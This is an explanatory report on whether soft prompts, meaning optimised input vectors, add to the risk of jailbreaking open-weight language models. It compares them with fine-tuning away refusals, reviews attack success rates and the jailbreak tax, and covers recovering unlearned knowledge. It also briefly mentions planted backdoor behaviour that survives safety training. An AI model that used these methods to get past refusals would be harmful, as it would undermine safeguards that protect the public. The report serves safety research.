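# Soft Prompts, Fine-Tuning and the Added Risk of Jailbreaking Open-Weight Models

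## The question and the terms it uses

A soft prompt is a string of numbers that takes the place of words in the input to a language model. An optimisation procedure, rather than a person, chooses the numbers. Researchers developed soft prompts to adapt one large model to many tasks with little computation and without retraining it, and they often steer a model better than careful wording does. This raises the safety question of whether a soft prompt could also get a model past the refusals that its developer trained into it.

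The question came up in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a good deal of informal AI safety research. A post there proposed breaking a soft prompt into a weighted mixture of ordinary text prompts, so that people could read what it does. A reader asked whether this would work as a jailbreak, a way to make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. The reader suspected that there "wouldn't be a point", because finding a soft prompt seemed to require a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does), and people who have the weights can get around the refusals in other ways. The reader allowed one exception, for someone who works with an AI company and has access to its proprietary models.

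The author's answer had two parts. One probably could find a jailbreaking soft prompt, and if the breakdown into text prompts worked, it might suggest ideas for other jailbreaks. But this would not "meaningfully increase" the threat that someone jailbreaks an open model. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Finding a jailbreaking soft prompt requires the model's weights.
2. Whoever holds the weights already has other ways around the safeguards.
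3. Those other ways work at least as well, for no more cost or skill.
4. So soft prompts hardly enlarge the threat to open-weight models.

The reader stated premises 1 and 2, but nobody in the thread stated premise 3, which the conclusion depends on. If the older methods were expensive, or left the model still refusing some requests, a soft prompt would give the holder of the weights something new. Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks, because the author mentioned ideas for other jailbreaks, and a plain-text jailbreak can be used without the weights once somebody has written it down. All three premises are claims about how models behave, so the sections below test each against measurements. The whole argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a new thing adds to what is already possible without it.

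"Decomposition" here means breaking a soft prompt down into ordinary prompts. Writers on AI misuse also use the word for something different, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since the pick is usually partly random, the same question can get different answers on different tries, and a model may refuse it on one try but not on another.

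Before any of this computation, the model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A text of *n* tokens becomes a table with *n* rows, and the rest of the model operates only on that table.

Training sets the weights, including the embeddings, by gradient descent. The procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above, the loss is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The procedure then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

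An ordinary prompt, or hard prompt, is made of text tokens. It changes the input and leaves the weights alone. Improving one is awkward for a computer, because there is no halfway point between two words and so gradient descent has nothing to slide along. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed this restriction. Write θ for the model's weights, *X* for the input, *P* for the prompt in front of it and *Y* for the desired output. With a hard prompt, one looks for the *P* that maximises

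$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where every row of *P* has to come from the model's own table of embeddings. In prompt tuning the rows of *P* become free parameters θ_P, and the quantity to maximise is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

with θ frozen and gradient descent acting on θ_P only. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of optimised vectors that stands where token embeddings would stand and matches no words.

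A soft prompt is very small. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five positions long contains 20,480 numbers. At that model size, somewhat longer soft prompts matched retraining all the parameters on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single position gave strong results. In smaller models, soft prompts did worse than retraining. These tasks were benign, so the results show how much a few vectors can steer a model, but not whether they can steer it past a refusal.

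Premise 1 rests on how this optimisation works. Finding which way to move the vectors requires tracing the loss back through all the layers of the model. This takes white-box access, which is the ability to read the weights and internal activations and to compute gradients through them. An ordinary chat service does not give this access, because it only accepts and returns text.

The finished vectors are also hard to read, which is the reason to decompose them. Lester and colleagues could interpret little in theirs beyond traces of the words used to initialise them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) note in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* that translating each vector of an effective soft prompt into vocabulary words can produce arbitrary or contradictory text.

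Fine-tuning is further training on new data that changes the model's weights. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model. This difference matters because fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it has already learned.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a huge body of text, then train it on instructions with good responses. In a later alignment stage, the model sees pairs of possible replies and learns to favour the one that people preferred. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money, where the preferred reply is a refusal that points out that embezzlement is a felony, and the other reply starts to explain how to do it. Training on many such pairs makes the model likely to refuse such requests rather than comply. No step in this procedure is designed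 to remove what the model learned about embezzlement during pretraining.

"Safeguard" will mean this trained tendency to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the word for any protective measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, which takes in the filters that a company runs around its model. Those filters are external safeguards here. The distinction matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a person who runs the model on their own machine can simply leave the filters out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes protections on the deployment side as largely unavailable after release. (The LessWrong author wrote "open source", which is usually a narrower category that also requires things like source code and documentation under free terms. Only the weights matter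 for this argument.)

Bengio and colleagues reserve "jailbreaking" for prompts that bypass safeguards. This report uses the term more broadly because premise 3 of the argument above compares prompts with interventions on the model. A jailbreak here is any input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. This includes fine-tuning the refusals away and prefilling, which means supplying the first words of the model's reply before it continues.

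### Attack success rate

Most studies of jailbreaks report a single number, the attack success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of replies under attack that a judge, usually another program, classifies as violating:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{violating, attack}}}{N_{\text{evaluated, attack}}}$$

The benchmark also reports this share for unmodified requests, because some models, such as Vicuna-7B, comply without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Vicuna-7B 50 unmodified harmful requests, and a judge that scored the content of the replies counted 24% of them as successes. An attack with a 34% success rate on this model therefore adds much less than that rate suggests.

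The main weakness of the number is that a useless reply can count as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. One attack, which needed only the ability to send text, translated the request into a less common language and translated the answer back. Under a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, it worked in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing, it worked in 4 of 150 (2.7%). Of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody has checked the language-model judge against human labels, and the researchers claim no statistical significance for the differences. Still, it is hard to count those 31 replies as successful attacks under any useful definition.

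The reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The same attack would therefore have a success rate of 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude from problems like these that two success rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Many published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions. They analyze attacks through prompts but not attacks that use the weights, which they say require a different setup. Premise 3, however, requires a comparison that involves the weights. A higher success rate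 for fine-tuning in one paper than for soft prompts in another would be weak evidence of a real difference unless the requests, the judges and the number of attempts also matched.

### Three states of a behaviour

Elicitation means bringing out behaviour or knowledge that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. It can bring out behaviour that is present in the weights but suppressed, or that someone planted there, but not behaviour that is absent from the weights. "Hidden behaviour" covers both the suppressed and the planted kinds.

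When a model refuses to give an answer, that answer is usually suppressed rather than removed. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, once each and without any attack, and it complied with none. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at the default level of randomness, and the judge that scored content found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject, so 50% is probably too high. But the researchers' interpretation, "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", fits what alignment training does, since a compliant reply had become unlikely but was still possible.

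Researchers can also look for suppressed knowledge inside the model. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the internal activations at each answer option. When a model answers correctly and nothing leads it to withhold the answer, the activations at the right option differ from those at the wrong ones in a consistent direction. On a new question, the method picks the option whose activations lie furthest in that direction. Dingeto then instructed eight models to answer contrary to what they knew. The method still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models could not answer. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, accuracy fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. The paper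 is a single-author preprint, and a model trained specifically to defeat the method can do so. Still, the results give some evidence that a model that will not answer is in a different internal state from one that cannot, even though the two look the same from outside.

Someone trains planted behaviour into a model's weights, typically so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. Bengio and colleagues list such secret interference under "tampering". Dingeto made a harmless version, a model that answers correctly when the trigger is present and wrongly when it is not. Without the trigger, Dingeto could still identify the right answer from the model's activations with an accuracy of 0.85. Earlier work that Dingeto cites found that deceptive behaviour planted by training can persist through later safety training, so the usual refusal training does not guarantee that a downloaded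 model is free of it.

A behaviour is absent when the model never learned it, for instance because the developer kept the relevant text out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a study in which filtering text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the related capabilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining did. A text prompt can supply missing information, but only if the person writing it already has that information.

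It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that failing to bring out a capability may only mean that the prompt was wrong. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) holds that there is no direct test of what a model knows. Ideally one would train a model from scratch on text that provably leaves the subject out. Failing that, the paper uses questions about authors invented for a benchmark, since no model trained before the benchmark can have read about them. Unlearning gives a weaker guarantee that knowledge is absent. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Anyone with the weights can do that fine-tuning, so knowledge that a chat user cannot reach may still be recoverable by someone who has downloaded the model.

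## Whether a soft prompt can act as a jailbreak

Training a soft prompt is another way to look for such knowledge. Whether it can overcome a refusal depends on how much a few trained vectors can change the behavior of a model whose weights stay fixed. The mechanics are easiest to see on a harmless task.

### Prompt tuning on a harmless task

Suppose someone wants a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. They collect *N* reviews with their correct labels and put *k* vectors in front of each review. Each vector contains *D* numbers, as many as the model's token embeddings do. At first these are random numbers or the embeddings of ordinary words. The model computes how likely the correct label is after each review, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to reduce the average loss. If *xᵢ* is a review, *yᵢ* its label and *P* the table of vectors, the aim is

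$$\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times D}} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(y_i \mid [P; x_i])$$

while the weights θ stay frozen. After training, the same *P* goes in front of any new review. Twenty vectors of dimension 4,096 make 81,920 numbers. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about one adjustable number for every 98,000 frozen ones.

The example outputs determine what the vectors make more likely, so searching for a jailbreak is the same kind of optimisation as training for sentiment, but with different outputs. The search can succeed only if some setting of those 81,920 numbers makes the frozen model comply.

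On benign tasks, good settings often exist. Lester and colleagues compared their soft prompts with text prompts for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, and a soft prompt on a model over 220 times smaller scored higher on SuperGLUE. (The comparison flatters soft prompts somewhat, since theirs drew on the full set of labelled examples and GPT-3 saw only a few.)

Lester and colleagues also found a case where soft prompts failed. Pretraining had taught one family of models to begin every output with a special marker. The researchers expected this to be easy to undo with fine-tuning but hard to undo with a soft prompt, because a prompt cannot adjust the part of the model that favours the marker. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label and scored 0%, though the largest model did well. Refusal is also trained into a model's weights, so a soft prompt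 may not override it, at least in a small model.

### What a soft prompt can express

Every text prompt is also a soft prompt whose rows are the embeddings of real tokens. The best soft prompt of a given length is therefore at least as good as the best text prompt of that length, though optimisation may not find it. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes a stronger method, which optimises the vectors at the prompt positions in every layer of the model, whereas a soft prompt sets them only at the input and the model computes the rest.

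Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with soft prompts on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, which had to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. They used BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale up to 100. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 and retraining all the weights scored 68.2. Soft prompts, which add vectors only at the input, scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Li and Liang conclude that prefixes have the most expressive power, followed by soft prompts and then text prompts. The results of Lester and colleagues suggest that soft prompts did worse here partly because the model was small, since theirs caught up with full retraining at 11 billion parameters.

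Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what these methods can do in principle. If a model always picks the most likely token, one-token prompts can produce at most as many different continuations as there are tokens in the vocabulary. This limit doesn't apply to a soft prompt, because its vector doesn't have to match any token. They got 24,426 different continuations by trying all 32,000 of LLaMA-7B's tokens as one-token prompts, and 46,812 by varying a single vector, without searching exhaustively.

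This extra room has limits, which come from the way a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, moves information between positions in the text. At each position *i*, an attention layer computes a share *Aᵢⱼ* for every position *j*. The shares add up to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the information at all positions, weighted by these shares. Call this output *tᵢ*. Now put one optimised vector *s* in front of the text, and let *aᵢ* be the share of attention that goes to it. Petrov and colleagues show that the shares for the rest of the text and the output become

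$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a_i\,W_V s + (1-a_i)\,t_i$$

where *W_V* is a matrix of frozen weights. If one word of the request received three times as much attention as another before, it still does. All that the vector adds is a push in the fixed direction *W_V s*, with a strength that depends on the text. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the shares, and with them which words receive the most attention. In later layers the push can alter attention too, but only in a restricted way.

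Petrov and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that they trained themselves. One learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix got 0%. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) but had no way to tell which one to do, so it scored about 25% on each. With a one-vector prefix for each task, it scored between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model that had learned the same four tasks, a twelve-vector prefix reached 93% on a combination of two of them, sorting and then adding one. The prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which none of the four tasks teaches. The prefix's small size does not explain this failure, because in a four-layer model, a form of fine-tuning with exactly as many adjustable parameters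 reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix got 0%.

Petrov and colleagues propose that the model works on all the tasks it knows in parallel, and that the push from the prefix selects which result comes out. The model's internal activations support this, because they form separate clusters depending on the prefix. Refusals would fit this explanation if the model can still produce the compliant answer and alignment training has mostly changed which reply gets selected. Petrov and colleagues think the success of adversarial text prompts indicates that alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them".

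### How firm these limits are

Several later theorems seem to contradict them. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by Petrov and others, proves that prefixing a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some transformer can compute any computable function when given the right text prompt. But both results only show that a transformer with suitable weights exists, and a person who has downloaded a particular model has to work with the weights it has. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier proofs that prompt tuning is universal for relying on transformers whose weights were designed for the purpose. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a transformer with given weights, there are small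 sets of examples that no soft prompt can make it reproduce, however long the prompt is.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) raises a more practical objection to the attention argument. It reports experiments in which prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, so the paper looks for another explanation. Its formula for the output is a version of the one above, so the dispute seems to be less about the algebra than about how much the algebra explains. Petrov and colleagues have also softened their claim. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

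The gap most relevant to jailbreaks is the position of the vectors. In most chat models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so vectors at the very front receive no information from the request and their internal states are the same for every request. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to prove that every soft prompt in front of the text is equivalent to some prefix, and so can do nothing that a prefix cannot. The proof does not apply to vectors placed after the request, because they do receive information from it. The main jailbreak study below used this arrangement, and Petrov and colleagues say explicitly that their results may not cover it.

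Another approach avoids attention altogether. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a well-trained model as an ideal statistician who has a prior belief about which task τ the text comes from and updates it on the prompt *s*:

$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

A long enough text prompt can make the model nearly certain of any task that had some probability in pretraining, but no prompt can raise a probability of zero.

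Genewein and colleagues tested how well prompts can steer a pretrained network, using small networks that predict coin flips. They pretrained the network on coins of every possible bias, then set as the target a single coin that comes up heads 20% of the time. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a text prompt of six flips can set the first prediction to 12.5% or 25% but not to 20%, and the prediction keeps shifting as more flips arrive. A soft prompt of six vectors reached optimal performance, and every possible six-flip prompt did worse. They then changed the target to a mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 80%. No prompt, soft or hard, was optimal for this mixture, because evidence from flips always narrows the network's estimate towards a single bias, but training the weights did work.

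Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could turn even untrained transformers, with random weights, into good predictors. This fits badly with the idea that soft prompts only bring out what the model learned in training. A few vectors can produce behaviour that the model never learned, at least when the behaviour is as simple as predicting coin flips and the examples contain all the relevant information. The researchers say that the limits of this effect are unclear.

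A soft prompt is therefore likely to overcome refusals. A suppressed answer still has some small probability, so the vectors only need to shift the model from refusing to answering. Any knowledge the model lacks would have to come from the examples used to train the vectors, so whoever supplied it would already have it, as with a text prompt. The evidence for this comes mostly from toy models, however, and large models have learned so much that it is often unclear which tasks are new to them.

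### The number of vectors as a measure of distance

If a behaviour is close to what a model already does, few vectors should be enough to bring it out. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Ross Nordby, an independent researcher, turns this idea into a measurement. Let *L*(*M*, 𝒟, *n*) be the loss of model *M* on the data 𝒟 for some task after the training of a soft prompt with *n* vectors, and let *T* be the loss that counts as good enough. The distance between the model and the behaviour is the smallest number of vectors that gets there:

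$$C(M, \mathcal{D}, T) = \min\{\, n \in \mathbb{N} : L(M, \mathcal{D}, n) \le T \,\}$$

Most tasks have no obvious *T*, so in practice Nordby looks for the length at which further vectors stop helping.

The experiments used small models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The language tasks included repeating a phrase indefinitely and predicting the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. In the pathfinding task the model had to write out the moves from one point to another on a small grid with obstacles. In the chess task it had to predict the moves of online games. For pathfinding and chess, a small trained network produced the vectors from extra information such as the players' ratings. The losses for the 160-million-parameter model were as follows (lower is better, and 0 is perfect):

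| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat one token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
| Predict eight tokens ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
| Pathfinding | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Chess | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The order is roughly what one would expect, since repeating a token is very close to what the model does anyway and a longer phrase is further away. In chess, the loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91. As a control, Nordby also trained soft prompts for ordinary next-token prediction on text like the models' training data, and these brought no improvement.

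Chess also shows a weakness of the measure, because even the model with the best score struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors improved surface features, such as the format of the moves, by reusing mechanisms unrelated to playing chess. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the capability. The count also depends on how well the optimisation worked. Most runs stopped before converging because computing power was limited, which may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 at pathfinding.

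The experiment closest to a jailbreak used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with a pretrained version and a chat version. Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat model predict ordinary web text again. Its loss fell from 2.334 to 2.307 with four vectors and to 2.294 with 64. Training 64 vectors for the pretrained model lowered its loss from 2.310 to 2.285, so the gap between the two models shrank from about 0.025 to about 0.009. In sample conversations, the chat model still behaved like an assistant but was far more willing to do questionable things, although the vectors had not been trained for that. This agrees with the view that chat training is shallow. But Nordby only measured loss on web text and looked at sample conversations, so there is no attack success rate to compare with other methods.

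Nordby considers the technique fairly resistant to misuse, partly because of premise 1 and partly because using the vectors requires a model that accepts embeddings as input. Both obstacles protect only models whose weights are private.

### A test on safety-trained models

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, seem to have been the first to test soft prompts thoroughly as jailbreaks. They tested their attack, which needed full white-box access, on four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard), all old and weak by the standards of 2026. In one version they trained separate vectors for each harmful request, and in another a single universal soft prompt for many requests.

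When trained and tested on the same requests, separate vectors succeeded on 100% of them for every model, except in one configuration on Vicuna, where the rate was 99.4%. These figures count a request as a success if any of several attempts during optimisation worked. With a stricter count, the success rate could be much lower, in one case 68.5%.

The universal version is more informative because it shows whether a soft prompt removes refusals in general or only for the requests it was trained on. To compare it with fine-tuning on Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues trained the vectors on 130 requests, a quarter of their collection, and tested both methods on the other 390. The soft prompt succeeded on 93.6% of these and fine-tuning on 88.8%, a difference of about 19 requests.

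It would be a mistake to conclude from this that soft prompts are the stronger attack:

- The soft prompt reached 93.6% after 90 training steps and fine-tuning reached 88.8% after 50. The soft prompt had matched fine-tuning after 30 steps, so it learned faster, but the paper does not establish how high fine-tuning would have gone.
- The training requests for the soft prompt came from the same collection as the test requests. Those for fine-tuning came from a different one.
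- The success rates rest on a check for stock refusal phrases, which can count useless replies as successes, as the translation attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues showed.

The result does support the more modest claim that a universal soft prompt gets past Llama 2's refusals about as often as a light fine-tune does. Schwinn and colleagues also report that the soft prompt took "significantly less memory (25%)", which could mean either a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. Optimizing a soft prompt for a single request took about four orders of magnitude fewer steps than comparable searches for a text jailbreak.

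Schwinn and colleagues trained the vectors only to make the model start complying and used no examples of harmful replies, so any harmful content in the output must have come from the model. If the replies had real content, this is good evidence that refusals suppress harmful content rather than remove it. To check, they also measured the text's perplexity and toxicity. Perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text, fell under attack for all four models, so the attack had not reduced the output to gibberish. A toxic-language detector gave significantly higher scores to the replies of three of the models. But the detector mostly picks up explicit language, so it would miss dangerous instructions that were polite and accurate, and it would not detect errors in instructions.

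### Facts the model was supposed to have forgotten

Schwinn and colleagues could check whether the model's answers were correct in one setting, where the questions had known answers. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 simple questions about the books, the original model got 34.5% right and the altered one 3.6%. With the best soft-prompt attack, the altered model got 30.9% right, which looks like an almost complete recovery.

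These three numbers are not directly comparable. The first two come from a single attempt at each question, while the 30.9% counts a question as correct if the right answer appeared at least once over many attempts. Asking the altered model each question 100 times, with the randomness turned up and no soft prompt, scored 27.8% on the same kind of count. The 30.9% also required reading draft answers from the model's intermediate layers. With the soft prompt and only the normal output, the best figure was 25.5%, slightly below the 27.8% from repeated asking. Soft prompts and repeated asking together reached 38.2%, so the two methods did not recover exactly the same facts.

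The experiment therefore shows clearly that much of the knowledge remained after unlearning, but it is much weaker evidence that a soft prompt is needed to recover it. A soft prompt trained on a quarter of the questions did recover 28.6% of the rest, so it had not just memorised how to unlock particular answers.

A second test used facts about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues taught these facts to Llama 2 and then applied two unlearning methods to a small part of them. Under ordinary questioning, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other. With soft prompts, it was between 0.49 and 0.54. This is weaker evidence of recovered facts than the Harry Potter questions provide, because word overlap can also rise when an answer has the right form.

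### How useful jailbroken replies are

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their jailbreak results, which is that they counted an attack as successful if the model responded to the request. They did not check whether the response was correct, or whether pushing a model towards compliance makes it invent more. Much of the research on jailbreaks has the same limit. This matters a great deal for marginal risk, because a wrong answer to a dangerous question does not help the person who asked it.

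Checking is hard, because judging a dangerous answer takes expertise and there is usually no version of the model without refusals to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around both problems. They took questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and made models refuse them, either through an instruction or through fine-tuning. Then they jailbroke the models and graded the answers. The original model, before anyone taught it to refuse, provides the baseline. If it answers a share *B* of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model is right in a share *J* of the cases in which it answers at all, the jailbreak tax is

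$$\text{JTax} = \frac{B - J}{B}$$

A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak restores the model's full ability. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The attack with the highest tax on these problems, about 91%, produced a jailbroken model that solved only about 8% of them.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, including fine-tuning, but did not test soft prompts. The tax, or the loss of ability in a jailbroken model, varied greatly between attacks and had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusal. It was highest for attacks in which a second model rewrites the request. Fine-tuning and a prompt with many examples of answered questions largely preserved the model's ability. Under the same attacks, larger models did not have a lower tax than smaller ones, and the tax did not consistently increase on harder problems.

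Since the refusals in these experiments were artificial, the researchers also tested real ones. They reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. As a baseline, they reworded problems in the same way with unicorns and magic potions, to rule out that the odd vocabulary alone caused mistakes. Some attacks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, a loss much smaller than 91% though still substantial.

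Other studies that Nikolić and colleagues cite had mixed results. One found that jailbreak techniques lower scores on a general knowledge test, and another found little loss on multi-step tasks, though it tried only one jailbreak. The good result for fine-tuning may be slightly inflated, because the attack retrained the model on correct answers to the same type of question, which gave it practice as well as removing its refusals.

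The effect of a soft prompt on accuracy has to be inferred from similar attacks. The most similar of the eight attacks uses gradients to search for a string of text to add after the request. It reduced accuracy on school mathematics far less than a rewriting attack with a similar success rate. This may be because it leaves the question itself unchanged, as a soft prompt does. Schwinn and colleagues chose not to change the embeddings of the request because they expected that doing so would reduce text quality.

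The Harry Potter results, however, suggest that a soft prompt can reduce accuracy when it is fitted too closely to its objective of making the model agree to answer. The best universal attack recovered 30.9% of the answers with one vector but 25.5% with twenty, which gave it more freedom to fit that objective. Soft prompts trained on a single question did worse than universal ones at every length. If the same holds for harmful requests, the soft prompts with the highest attack success rates may not give the most useful replies.

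## Decomposing a soft prompt into ordinary prompts

Soft prompts do not normally transfer between models, as Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill note in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), so one that gets past a model's refusals normally won't do so on another. The other model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, its weights come from a separate training run, so the same numbers have a different effect. Soft prompts also don't work in a chat service that accepts only text. Anyone can type an ordinary prompt into any model.

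A text with the same effect as a soft prompt would therefore weaken premise 1, because people without the weights could use it, possibly even on models whose weights have not been released. The LessWrong author wanted to explain the soft prompt, not replace it, and a text can do one without doing the other.

### The formula and an example

The author proposed to run the model on several ordinary prompts at once and combine its predictions. Under each prompt, the model gives every candidate token *t* a probability. The method takes the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplies them by a weight *wᵢ* for each prompt and adds them up:

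$$\log p(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \log p(t \mid \text{prompt}_i) - \log Z$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To decompose a soft prompt, one looks for prompts and weights that make the mixture predict the same tokens as the soft prompt.

The post imagined a soft prompt trained to produce positive text. A readable decomposition might give a weight of +0.8 to "Write a positive review" (prompt A) and −0.4 to "Write a negative review" (prompt B). Suppose that only three words can come next:

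| | good | bad | fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A, weight +0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Prompt B, weight −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weighted product | 1.89 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

For "good", the weighted product is 0.7^0.8 × 0.1^−0.4, or about 1.89. The three products add up to *Z*, about 2.60, and dividing each by *Z* gives the last row. The negative weight pushes the mixture away from whatever prompt B predicts, so "good" goes from seven times as likely as "bad" under prompt A alone to about ten times as likely in the mixture. A plain weighted average of the probabilities would not work here, because it would give "bad" a probability of −0.2.

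The formula is a version of product of experts, an older technique that multiplies the predictions of several models together. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, used it to control style. They took a model that was writing a fairy tale for children, subtracted 0.6 times a model that wrote for adults, and got a more childish story. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses three models with weights of 1, α and −α. The LessWrong post added the idea of using such a mixture to interpret a soft prompt.

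Dekoninck and colleagues divide the weights by their sum, which would turn +0.8 and −0.4 into +2 and −1. The mixture in the example would then be about 0.96, 0.003 and 0.04, a far stronger preference for "good". The ratio between the weights shows which prompts push in which direction, but the strength of their effect also depends on the weights' overall size.

### Finding the weights

Once someone has chosen the prompts, finding the best weights is easy. The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. For a soft prompt with predictions *p*ₛ, the divergence from the mixture is

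$$D(w) = \sum_t p_s(t)\log p_s(t) \;-\; \sum_i w_i \sum_t p_s(t)\log p(t \mid \text{prompt}_i) \;+\; \log Z(w)$$

The first term does not depend on the weights, the second is linear in them, and log *Z* is convex in them. *D* is therefore convex, so any procedure that keeps lowering *D* will reach the best weights. Averaging *D* over many inputs and text positions keeps it convex.

Choosing the prompts is much harder. A commenter in the thread called it the hardest step of the plan, because one would have to guess in advance which strategies a soft prompt might have learned.

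### Why the mixture is not a jailbreak prompt

Even a perfect decomposition would not produce a single text prompt. In the example, there may be no text that leads the model to predict 0.73, 0.07 and 0.20. Running the mixture requires running the model on every prompt in it for each new token and getting the full list of token probabilities each time. Dekoninck and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids up to 64% of the model calls, but it still needs the probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not supply.

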